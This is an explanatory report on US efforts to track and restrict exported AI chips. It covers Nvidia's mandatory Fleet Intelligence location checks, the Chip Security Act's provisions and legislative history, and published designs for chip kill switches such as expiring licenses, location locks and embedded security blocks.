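On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent GPUs to AI developers) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the service had been largely opt-in until then. Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person after shipment.

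The change also affects American firms with foreign operations, such as International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-center GPUs so far, a small fraction of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025. The requirement will raise that number, but only among neoclouds. It does not cover foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, and a smuggler's shell company could pose as one.

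Nvidia set no starting date or penalty for the requirement. It could presumably refuse further sales to a provider that did not comply, but it would lose revenue each time. A government rule would not depend on a seller's willingness to turn away customers, and it would also bind Nvidia's competitors.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main proposal for such a rule is the Chip Security Act. Its sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a detailed version for the annual defense bill in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. Lawmakers have since negotiated over the defense bill, so the terms below may not all be in the final version.

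The amendment covers AI chips, and computers that contain them, in the export-control categories 3A090, 4A090 and 5A002.z, along with close equivalents. It excludes ordinary central processors, network switches, and products not designed or marketed for data centers. Gaming GPUs would therefore be exempt unless a company marketed them for data centers.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that somebody exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be on the chip. It could be any of these:

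- periodic audits or inventories at the site that BIS approved
- periodic confirmations that every chip is accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable
- signal timing through a trusted landmark server, with secure software or firmware on the chip's side
- another method, or a combination, that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

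The bill calls the company's confirmations "attestations," but they are statements by people, not signed reports from chips. They also come with the condition that the American company keep continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions and from different companies. It might accept confirmations from a large American cloud company in Japan but require signal timing from a new reseller in Malaysia. The four options differ greatly in strength, and an auditor who reads printed labels once a year would satisfy the first, so how much the law achieves would depend heavily on these choices.

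| Time after enactment | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Begin assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years | Report on possible improvements, and again each year for three years |

Commerce may require improved mechanisms up to two years after it finishes assessing them. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027, but better ones might not arrive until about December 2030. By then, many of the chips on sale in 2026 would be near the end of their use in frontier training. The rule would cover chips already abroad only if somebody transferred them again.

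The study of improvements would require Commerce to examine ways to stop owners from disabling or manipulating the mechanisms, and to estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each one on a large scale. Commerce would also have to consider whether a mechanism slows the chip down or creates new security holes. It could recommend looser export rules for chips with good mechanisms, which would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build them in.

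The final rule "may", but does not have to, require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Without the reporting requirement, a company could run the checks, find that 500 chips had stopped responding, and not tell BIS until asked.

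The amendment would also let Commerce keep something close to a chip registry, a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Commerce could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, shipping or guarding the chips. Convergence Analysis had found no US precedent for requiring foreign companies to report sales between themselves. This clause could provide that authority, at least for chips under US export control.

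Three of the amendment's limits matter for controlling AI training. The amendment would not apply to chips inside the United States, where the largest known data centers are. It would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could also waive all the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with a large supply of foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

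### From the first bill to the defense bill

Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025, with three other Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois. That version was stricter about the method. AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025) summarizes it as requiring Commerce to mandate location verification before export and companies to report diversion or tampering. Huizenga also drafted the Act as an amendment to the previous year's defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but the Act was still pending in 2026.

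The Chip Security Act gained new urgency from the Supermicro smuggling case, in which US prosecutors indicted one of the company's co-founders in March 2026. A week later, on March 26, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Act. wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, which reproduces the congressional record, lists the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes it as a voice vote.

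Revisions to the bill extended its deadlines and weakened its requirements. Rehman compared the committee's text with the original and found that the deadlines for basic mechanisms and for setting up the reporting of diversion and tampering had both grown from 180 days to one year. The deadline for assessing better mechanisms moved from one year to two, and Commerce no longer had to require the improvements it identified. The reporting duty was still mandatory in March, but by June it was optional, and Commerce had to impose mechanisms only to the extent that its recommendations to Congress supported them.

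Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. No direct evidence supports this, but Huizenga credited "industry feedback" and technical help from the administration in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

In July the Act was also due to be added to the Senate's defense bill through the manager's amendment, a package of changes backed by senior senators, according to a press report reprinted in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The amendment would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Senate Democrats were then blocking debate on the whole bill over its cost and the war in Iran. The House passed its own defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes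 to 212, and Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes most of the Democratic opposition to the same war.

On December 8, 2026, negotiators released the combined text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It includes all three chip measures, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the text on December 9, and final votes in both chambers were to follow. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. They were not law as of December 9.

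### The dispute in the United States

The technology industry has opposed all three measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible."

That objection was stronger against the original bill than it is against the June amendment, which limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Companies could also comply through audits, which need no new technology. Fleet Intelligence is good evidence that software can check the locations of recent Nvidia chips without new hardware, but weaker evidence for other companies' chips. It also doesn't show whether the check would work against an owner trying to defeat it, since Nvidia first built the tool for customers who wanted it to work.

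Cost is a related complaint. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that BIS would need ten more employees under the committee's version, at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. It also estimated that companies would spend less than $214 million a year supplying information, which is the threshold at which a mandate counts as expensive. That second figure excludes the cost of the mechanisms themselves. Exporters of advanced chips already need a license, which BIS is free to refuse, so the budget office does not count new license conditions as a mandate. Chipmakers could therefore pay much more than the estimate, especially if Commerce demanded frequent audits.

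Supporters respond mainly by citing smuggling cases. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* recounts an alleged scheme in which the defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. Signal timing would have exposed both tricks, because it relies on the chip's key, not its label. An audit might have missed them, so the case is stronger evidence for signal timing, one of the mechanisms the Act permits, than for the Act as a whole.

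The Act has backers in both parties, but they do not all want it for the same reason. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbied for the committee vote, likewise treated the Act as national security legislation in its *Action Alert* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, added that it would protect American jobs and industry. American Compass says that it, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, all conservative groups, urged House leaders to keep strong chip export controls in the final defense bill.

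Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a recent hearing that some of the company's chips had ended up in China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll. He also argued that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. Location checks are compatible with that position and would cost Nvidia far less than a ban on sales. The company could even benefit from them, since officials might approve more exports if they could see where the chips went.

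Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman objects that its "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Commerce could require such audits in its regulations, since an audit at an unpredictable time would still be periodic in the ordinary sense. But the Act would not require Commerce to do so, and companies that must prepare a secure building for visitors would have practical reasons to ask for advance notice.

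Rehman also wants the record of exported chips to be mandatory, because it would help with enforcement now and could later help to verify an international treaty. Under the June wording, Commerce could instead leave each company to keep its own list. The United States would then have location checks on exported chips but no central registry, so nobody could add up one buyer's purchases from several sellers.

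## What counts as a kill switch

A location check can reveal that a chip has left its registered site, but it doesn't stop whoever has the chip from using it. A kill switch would let someone other than the owner shut the chip down. People use the term for several different mechanisms, some of which don't involve chips. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a US bill under which the Department of Homeland Security could order the throttling or shutdown of AI models that cost $100 million or more to train. A developer could comply by turning off the model, and the same chips could then run a different one.

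A kill switch on the chip would work no matter which model the owner was running. No AI chip on the market is known to have one, and Nvidia denies that its GPUs do, so the mechanisms below come from proposals and published designs.

### Ways to stop a chip

The simplest kill switch is a stop command. An authority sends the chip a signed order, the firmware checks the signature, and the chip shuts down within seconds. The chip has to be connected to receive the order. The owner might not know the feature exists until somebody uses it. A second order could restart the chip, if the designer allowed for one.

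An operating license permits a chip to do a limited amount of work, after which the chip stops until it receives a new license. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, notes that a regulator could shut down chips simply by not issuing new licenses. Licensing can work even for air-gapped chips, which have no connection to outside networks, because the owner could email the regulator a list of device IDs and load the licenses by hand. Such a scheme would be hard to keep secret from owners, because they have to obtain the renewals.

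A licensing system can also slow down a chip that lacks a current license instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) leaves both possibilities open. In a design from RAND that Ansari describes, a GPU without a current license runs at 1 percent of its computing performance. At that speed, a 100-day training run on 29,000 H100s would take 27 years. For frontier training, this has practically the same effect as stopping the chips, but the owner could still run tests or copy data off the machine. A milder slowdown is hardly a kill switch, since the same run would take only 200 days at half speed.

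A location lock makes a chip's operation depend on where it is. IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. If nobody can verify the chip's location, the lock could disable it completely or only slow its connections to other chips until the owner explains the problem. Slower connections would hinder large training runs most, because those runs depend on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise proposes that chips deactivate or limit themselves in unauthorized areas.

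A location lock is harder to use in an air-gapped data center than a license is. The owner can carry a license into the building on a storage device, but can't do the same with a signal-timing check, because the signal's travel time is the evidence of where the chip is. Such a site would need an exemption or an inspector who could vouch for its location.

Finally, a chip could disable itself permanently when somebody tampers with it. In one design that Ansari describes, sensors detect a physical intrusion and the chip blows microscopic fuses. This works offline and nobody can undo it, so a false alarm would destroy a chip that may have cost $34,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a chip might deactivate or alert the authorities after "sustained unexpected movement," but a permanent shutdown would be a poor response to movement, because an honest owner could be moving the chip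 to a new building.

A tamper lock is better seen as protection for a license or a location lock than as a kill switch in its own right. An authority cannot use it to choose when a chip stops, and it does not affect owners who leave the hardware alone.

| Mechanism | Who or what stops the chip | Must the chip be online? | Does the owner know? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | An authority sends an order | Yes | Only if the maker discloses it | Usually, by a second order |
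| Expiring license | The authorizer does not renew it | No | Yes, because the owner has to obtain renewals | Yes, with a new license |
| License that slows the chip | The authorizer does not renew it | No | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, with a new license |
| Location lock | Firmware, if no server confirms an allowed location | Yes, if it uses signal timing | Usually, because the owner has to keep the connection open | Yes, once a server confirms the location |
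| Tamper lock | Sensors on the chip | No | Only if the maker discloses it | No, if it blows fuses |

### Why the designs stop by default

If a smuggler moves a cluster of chips to an unknown warehouse and disconnects it from the internet, the chips can still train a model because they only need to exchange data with each other. An authority would have no network path for sending them a stop command. It could try to broadcast the command by radio if the chips had receivers, but it would not know where to aim, and a metal enclosure would block the signal. Petrie (2025) concludes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are hidden, shielded and offline.

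A designer therefore has to decide what the chip should do when no message arrives. The reader David Leppik described this choice in a comment on Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). In a server farm that blocks remote connections, a remote-control feature would either do nothing, which Leppik called "fail-enabled mode," or disable the chip, which he called "fail-disabled mode." A stop command is fail-enabled, so an owner can evade it by cutting the connection.

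An expiring license is fail-disabled, because an owner who cuts off all contact with the authorizer gets no more licenses and the chips stop when the current ones run out. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch, like the handle a train driver has to keep holding for the train to move. In the 2025 design, a chip's allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs one would need a new license to use it.

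This more reliable method is also slower. A stop command works in seconds on a connected chip, but an authorizer who refuses a renewal has to wait for the current license to expire. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, to give honest owners time to repair a broken connection or bring in licenses on storage devices. But if all of Colossus 2, a very large cluster, trained one model, it could pass 10^26 FLOP well before a week-long license expired.

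Chips that stop by default can also stop when nobody has decided to stop them. If the authorizer's office burned down, the chips would eventually stop, just as if it had refused every renewal. A stop command does not have this problem, but it is useful mainly against owners who keep their chips connected, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

### Kill switches and backdoors

Kill switches and backdoors are often mentioned together, including in Nvidia's statement that its chips have neither. A kill switch stops a device. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, which the owner does not know about or has not agreed to, and someone might use it to read data, change software or shut the device down.

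A secret stop command would be both a kill switch and a backdoor. A hidden program that copied a customer's models would be only a backdoor, since the chip would keep working. An operating license that the seller documents and the buyer accepts would be a kill switch without being a backdoor. In January 2024, CNAS proposed operating licenses of this open kind and rejected secret monitoring and insecure "back doors."

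A feature can be publicly disclosed and still be called a back door. The US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device, in 1993 and kept a way for officials to read the messages it protected. The government announced this access publicly, although it kept the encryption algorithm secret. CNAS (2024) describes Clipper as having a back door, and contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Disclosure alone evidently doesn't satisfy critics if the feature exposes the user's private data. An operating license doesn't have to expose any, because the authorizer only needs to know which chip the license is for.

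Consent is harder to judge than secrecy. A company that buys a new chip with a license requirement in the contract has agreed to it. But a firmware update could also add Petrie's 2024 design to chips that owners already have, and Petrie suggests requiring the update for easy approval of future chip purchases or for warranty coverage. An owner who installs it for those reasons has had little real choice. Calling the update a backdoor would be misleading because the owner knows what it does, but the owner could still reasonably object to losing control of hardware that came without the restriction.

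A license requirement is supposed to work without the consent of someone who buys smuggled chips, so secrecy is a more useful test than consent for whether a mechanism is a backdoor. The dispute over consent is mostly about who should be able to impose a kill switch.

### Borderline cases

Cloud companies already cut off customers by suspending their accounts. Ansari reports that this practice is widely used and rates it as deployable now, while hardware off-switches still need research and development. A suspension is not a kill switch, because the cloud company owns the chips and can rent them to somebody else an hour later, although the two could feel much the same to a customer in the middle of a training run. A suspension also has no effect on a customer who moves to another provider or buys chips.

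A manufacturer can refuse to supply firmware updates, for example to a country under sanctions. The chips then miss security fixes but keep working, so this is normally not a kill switch either. It would become one if the chips had the security module that CNAS proposed, which blocks a chip unless its firmware is up to date. That rule is meant to make owners install fixes, but the manufacturer could use it to stop a particular customer's chips by declaring the old version out of date and withholding the new one. An authority might gain the power to disable chips this way without anybody asking for a kill switch.

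Intel On Demand is a commercial product that lets customers activate extra features on Intel server processors. According to Ansari, RAND compared its slow-down license to this product. The technology is similar, since Intel describes an attestation service that can verify certificates of the hardware's state and metering. But a customer who never activates an On Demand feature still has the processor they paid for, while a GPU slowed to 1 percent has lost almost all its value to the buyer. On Demand is good evidence that a chipmaker can sell hardware with locked features, but weak evidence that the locks would withstand an owner with the time and money to attack them.

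A phone owner who remotely locks a stolen phone is using a stop command, but not a kill switch as the term is used here, because the owner gives the order. Nvidia rejects the comparison between such features and a GPU kill switch for the same reason. Blocking stolen phones from mobile networks is a closer parallel. IAPS describes registers that check each phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones, so that a network can refuse to connect those that match. Someone other than the phone's holder makes that decision, but it only denies the phone a service. The phone can still take pictures, just as a GPU that a network refused to connect could still do arithmetic.

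### Could a location check become a kill switch?

The most important case for current policy is the ping-based location check, the bill writers' term for signal timing. Trade coverage sometimes treats locating a chip and restricting its use as the same ability. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, for example, credits the same methods with tracing a chip's destination and limiting where it will work, but being able to trace a chip does not mean being able to limit where it works. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia representatives privately told him they could implement the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia could consider tracking feasible and still oppose every kill switch.

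*The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, distinguishes a ping-based location check from a kill switch. It argues that the software for the check could not disable a chip or change its performance, and that a chip would keep running AI workloads even after it was moved. It also argues that the check is not a backdoor, because the software would be openly documented, under the owner's control and unable to read the chip's data.

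This is correct for the check as described, because the result stays with the server and nothing on the chip depends on it.

Critics worry that location checks could later be turned into a location lock. The server could send its result back to the chip as a signed confirmation, and new firmware could stop the chip if no confirmation arrived within, say, a day. The lock would reuse the chip's secret key, the landmark servers and the regular exchange of messages. IAPS, which favors location checks, lists remote lockdown and throttling among the actions regulators might take in the future. CNAS similarly said that its on-chip mechanisms "need not be used immediately" once chips had them.

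The Senate's original Chip Security Act of May 2025 told the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and, within two years of finishing the study, to require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* took the quoted phrase to mean slowing the chips down or adding a kill switch. That seems a fair reading, since it is hard to see what other change to a smuggled chip would be worth making.

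The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives dropped the phrase, but still let Commerce study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use and require enhanced mechanisms later. Under the June wording, nobody may interpret the Act as directing Commerce to require a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism (a location lock). This is weaker than a ban, although CAIS Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The same list leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact, but whether those powers would extend to a kill switch is a separate legal question.

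A chipmaker already signs the firmware for its chips, so it could write an update that stops them even without a location check. The worry about a shared channel can therefore be overstated, though the check would add regular contact with the chip and a reason to act if the chip fails it. An owner's main protection is the ability to refuse an update, and Reuters described Nvidia's location software in 2025 as optional. That protection is weaker for the foreign cloud companies that now have to use Fleet Intelligence. If a later version included a lock, they might have to accept it to keep buying chips.

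## How an expiring license stops a chip

An order to stop may not reach a hidden chip, so the published designs give each chip a license to run that expires. James Petrie's 2024 firmware design might work on chips that owners already have, while his 2025 embedded design would build the lock into thousands of places on a new chip. RAND's design slows an unlicensed chip instead of halting it, and a fourth design puts a separate processor beside the AI chip to guard it.

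### A license in the firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out to design the simplest license that could work. It is a small file with four parts:

- an allowance, measured in clock cycles
- the device ID of the only chip that may use the license
- a license ID, which is a number that rises with each new license
- the authorizer's signature on the rest of the file

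A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that synchronizes a processor's circuits. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count its own, and the count closely follows how long the chip has been running. The design only has to turn chips on or off, so what the chip computes during each cycle doesn't matter.

The lock works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, it checks the chipmaker's signature on its firmware, as many chips already do. The firmware contains the authorizer's public key, so an owner who swapped in a different key would invalidate that signature.
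2. The firmware looks for a license in the chip's permanent memory. It checks that the device ID matches, that the license ID is higher than any used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature fits the authorizer's public key.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one.
4. If a license passes, the chip records its ID as used and adds the allowance to a usage meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
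5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The signature check stops owners from writing their own licenses, and the device ID stops them from copying one license to thousands of chips. Each new license must have a higher ID than the last, so an owner can't reuse a license, and one who loads license 12 before license 11 can never use license 11.

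Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion ticks a second, a chip uses this up in about a week:

- 10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds
- 588,000 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 6.8 days

A chip running at half that speed would take two weeks to use up a license but would do the same amount of work. The 100-day training run on 29,000 H100s would need about 15 of these licenses per chip, or some 430,000 in all. Most of the licensing process could be automated. Petrie suggests that a regulator decide who gets licenses and sign them, and that the chipmaker distribute them through servers it already runs.

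The design depends on firmware verification with rollback protection and on permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Without the first, an owner could reinstall firmware that has no lock. Petrie rates three more features as moderately important: attestation of the firmware version and of license use, tamper protection, and redundant meters. AI chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and cancel the rest of the license if their readings differed.

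Nvidia's H100 has rollback protection, which needs secure permanent memory, so Petrie infers that the chip has both essential features. The amount of this memory that is free limits how quickly an authorizer could stop a chip, but Nvidia's product brief does not include that figure.

### How many licenses a chip can accept

The chip must keep a record of used licenses that its owner cannot reset. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could copy its contents, use a license, and then restore the copy so that the license looked new. One-time fuses are much safer, but they cannot change from 1 back to 0. Ordinary binary counting requires that change, so a counter made of fuses uses up one fuse for every license instead.

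Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If it has 100 and has to last five years, each license must cover an average of at least 18 days.

| Spare fuse bits | Shortest average license if the chip is to run for five years |
|---|---|
| 10 | 183 days |
| 50 | 37 days |
| 100 | 18 days |
| 268 | 6.8 days (the sample license) |
| 1,825 | 1 day |

An authorizer that changed its mind hours after issuing an 18-day license would have to wait nearly 18 days for the chip to stop. By then, the cluster of 29,000 H100s would have completed 18 percent of its 100-day run. The 6.8-day sample license would shorten the wait, but a chip with 100 spare bits would run out of fuses in less than two years. It could then accept no more licenses, even if its owner had followed every rule.

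Restarts use up fuses too. A chip in this design loses its unused allowance when it powers off, because saving the allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. If a chip restarted every 30 days, it would use two 18-day licenses between restarts and lose the last six days of the second. Its 100 fuses would last about four years.

Owners could also save up licenses. Petrie recommends that a chip be able to store several so that it does not stop in the middle of a job, but a chip with two spare 18-day licenses in addition to its current one could run for up to 54 days after the authorizer cut it off. The authorizer could require attestation that the chip had used its earlier licenses before issuing more. Even so, allowing honest owners a larger reserve would mean a slower cutoff.

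A chip can avoid the fuse limit by generating a random number, called a nonce, for each license request. The owner sends the nonce to the authorizer, and the chip accepts only a license signed for it. The chip can then reject old licenses without keeping a record of them, so it can accept as many new ones as the authorizer issues. However, somebody has to contact the authorizer after every restart, whereas the file-based version lets an owner keep a license ready. Petrie proposed the nonce method as a fallback in 2024 and built the next design around it.

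### A lock in thousands of places

The firmware design relies on a single license check, so anyone who bypasses it can use the whole chip. Petrie's embedded off-switch would instead spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, each with its own random number generator, signature checker and meter.

Each block also controls a small circuit that the chip needs to compute, such as one that adds numbers or one that routes data. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and generates a nonce. Other circuits collect the nonces and send them out, usually through the chip's owner, and the authorizer signs a license for each one. A block that receives a valid license adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation its circuit performs. When the allowance is zero, the block stops the circuit. Some additions or data transfers then fail,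 which ruins the chip's results.

The circuits that carry nonces and licenses do not need special protection because the block would reject a forged license. The main version of the block stores no secret because it needs only the authorizer's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the wiring.

Reuse of an old license is practically impossible. Suppose a million chips with 1,000 blocks each received two licenses per block per day for five years. That makes about 3.65 × 10^12 licenses. A 128-bit nonce has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26. (Petrie's paper gives 1 in 10^25, apparently because of a slip in multiplying, but the difference has no practical importance.)

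The blocks would take up little of the chip. Most of each block is the signature checker, for which Petrie cites a published circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. The random number generator needs only about 70 transistors. At four transistors per gate, the arithmetic is:

- 9,000 × 4 = 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 per block
- 10,000 blocks × 40,000 = 400 million transistors
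- 400 million ÷ 80 billion in an H100 = 0.5 percent

The sum is correct, but Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors "appears tight" once designers add protections normal in smartcards and payment terminals, such as detectors for sudden voltage changes and circuits that disguise the chip's power use. If these made each block ten times as large, 10,000 blocks would take up 5 percent of the chip, a serious cost for a chipmaker. Using 1,000 of the larger blocks would bring that back to 0.5 percent, though an attacker would have fewer locks to defeat. Disguising power use also matters less here than in a payment card, because it mainly protects secret keys and the main version of the block has none. Ansari's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt the published block size, but it casts less doubt on whether the design would fit.

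The number of blocks also determines how much data each request contains. A 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks need 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks need 160. Petrie's figure of about 10 kilobytes fits a chip with roughly 1,000 blocks, not the 10,000 used in the calculation of chip area. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the cluster of 29,000 chips would send 4.6 gigabytes of nonces for each round of licenses. The returned signatures would take up about four times as much data, since each is 64 bytes for a common type of key.

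An ordinary data center could send that much in seconds. The decision would be harder at an air-gapped one, because staff would have to carry gigabytes of random-looking numbers out of the building, and nobody could easily tell nonces from encrypted company secrets. Petrie acknowledges that leaks are a worry even at 10 kilobytes per chip.

The authorizer's workload would grow as well. If 20 million chips each had 10,000 blocks and every block needed a new license each day, the authorizer would have to produce 2.3 million signatures a second. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists checking licenses across even hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research problem. Longer licenses or fewer blocks would reduce the workload, but longer licenses would also delay a cutoff.

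Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the others. One variant has no random number generator and makes its nonces from a block ID and a counter. Daily licenses for five years would use about 2,000 fuse bits in each of these blocks, far more than the firmware design might have for a whole chip. Another variant shares a secret key with the authorizer, in case quantum computers someday break the usual signatures.

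The most unusual variant uses no cryptography. While the block is still in a trusted facility, the manufacturer writes 10,000 random bits into it and gives the authorizer a copy. Each nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid license must contain the bits at those positions. After 100 licenses, enough for five years of monthly renewals and some restarts, the owner has seen at most 5,000 of the bits. The owner would still have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in the next license, which leaves 2^25, or about 34 million, possibilities. If the block takes a second to check each guess, trying them all takes about a year.

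So many locks create a reliability problem, because a fault in any one block could spoil an honest owner's work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage this with the methods they already use for other repeated circuits. Chipmakers would also have to fit the blocks into the layout without slowing the surrounding circuits.

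### RAND's version

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called their scheme offline licensing. Kulp later co-wrote *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which divides such schemes into licenses, meters and "throttling actions," meaning what the chip does when it has no valid license. Petrie's firmware design is one way to implement those three parts.

RAND considered a wider choice of meters. A chip could count its arithmetic operations, the energy it uses, the data it moves to and from memory, or the data it exchanges with other chips. Some of these are better than clock cycles at singling out AI training. For example, a limit on data exchanged with other chips would mostly affect large jobs that run on many chips at once, and would not affect a scientist using a single GPU. Using several meters would also make cheating harder, since an owner would have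 to falsify all of them consistently.

Throttling can also be selective, so a chip without a license might move data to memory more slowly but do everything else at full speed. In RAND's version, an unlicensed GPU runs at 1 percent of its normal performance, so an owner would need 2.9 million unlicensed H100s to match 29,000 licensed ones.

RAND suggests adapting the H100's existing performance counters to meter AI chips. Ansari considers this the cheapest method and the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia built the counters to help engineers find faults and they are accessible through the firmware. Ansari would use them mainly for domestic rules, where the regulator deals with cooperative cloud companies.

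Intel On Demand, the commercial precedent for such licenses, now looks like a weaker one. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the program's software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. Customers had complained of paying twice for the same hardware. The program's apparent end suggests that buyers will resist even mild licensing of hardware features unless they get something in return, such as access to chips that export rules would otherwise deny them.

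### A guard processor beside the chip

A meter that counts clock cycles can't distinguish training a frontier model from forecasting the weather. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, proposed a lock that could. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor." All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could examine the work and block it. The smaller processor's design would be open to inspection, so governments that distrust each other could all examine it. Chipmakers would be unlikely to open the design of an entire AI chip.

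With this arrangement, a chip could do small jobs without a license and would need one only for a training run above a set number of FLOP. The guarantee processors would keep count by attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result. If one chip did 3 × 10^15 FLOP of work and passed the result to a second chip, which added 2 × 10^15, the second chip's receipt would show a total of 5 × 10^15 FLOP. The guarantee processor would block any operation that took the total over the limit, unless the owner had a license. The count is harder to keep when results that share a source are later combined, because the processors must not count the shared work twice.

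An authority could also require a license for all use of the chip, which would make the guarantee processor an ordinary kill switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting that power with a "baseline ruleset," a list of uses that the chip always allows, which they compare to a bill of rights. The list might include work on small clusters or running models that authorities had approved as safe. However, it would be hard to force owners to update these permanent rules, so a loophole could last as long as the chip.

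The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update every, say, three months and block the AI chip if the update did not arrive. As with CNAS's security module, whoever signed the updates could stop the chip by withholding one, though the chip might keep running for up to three months.

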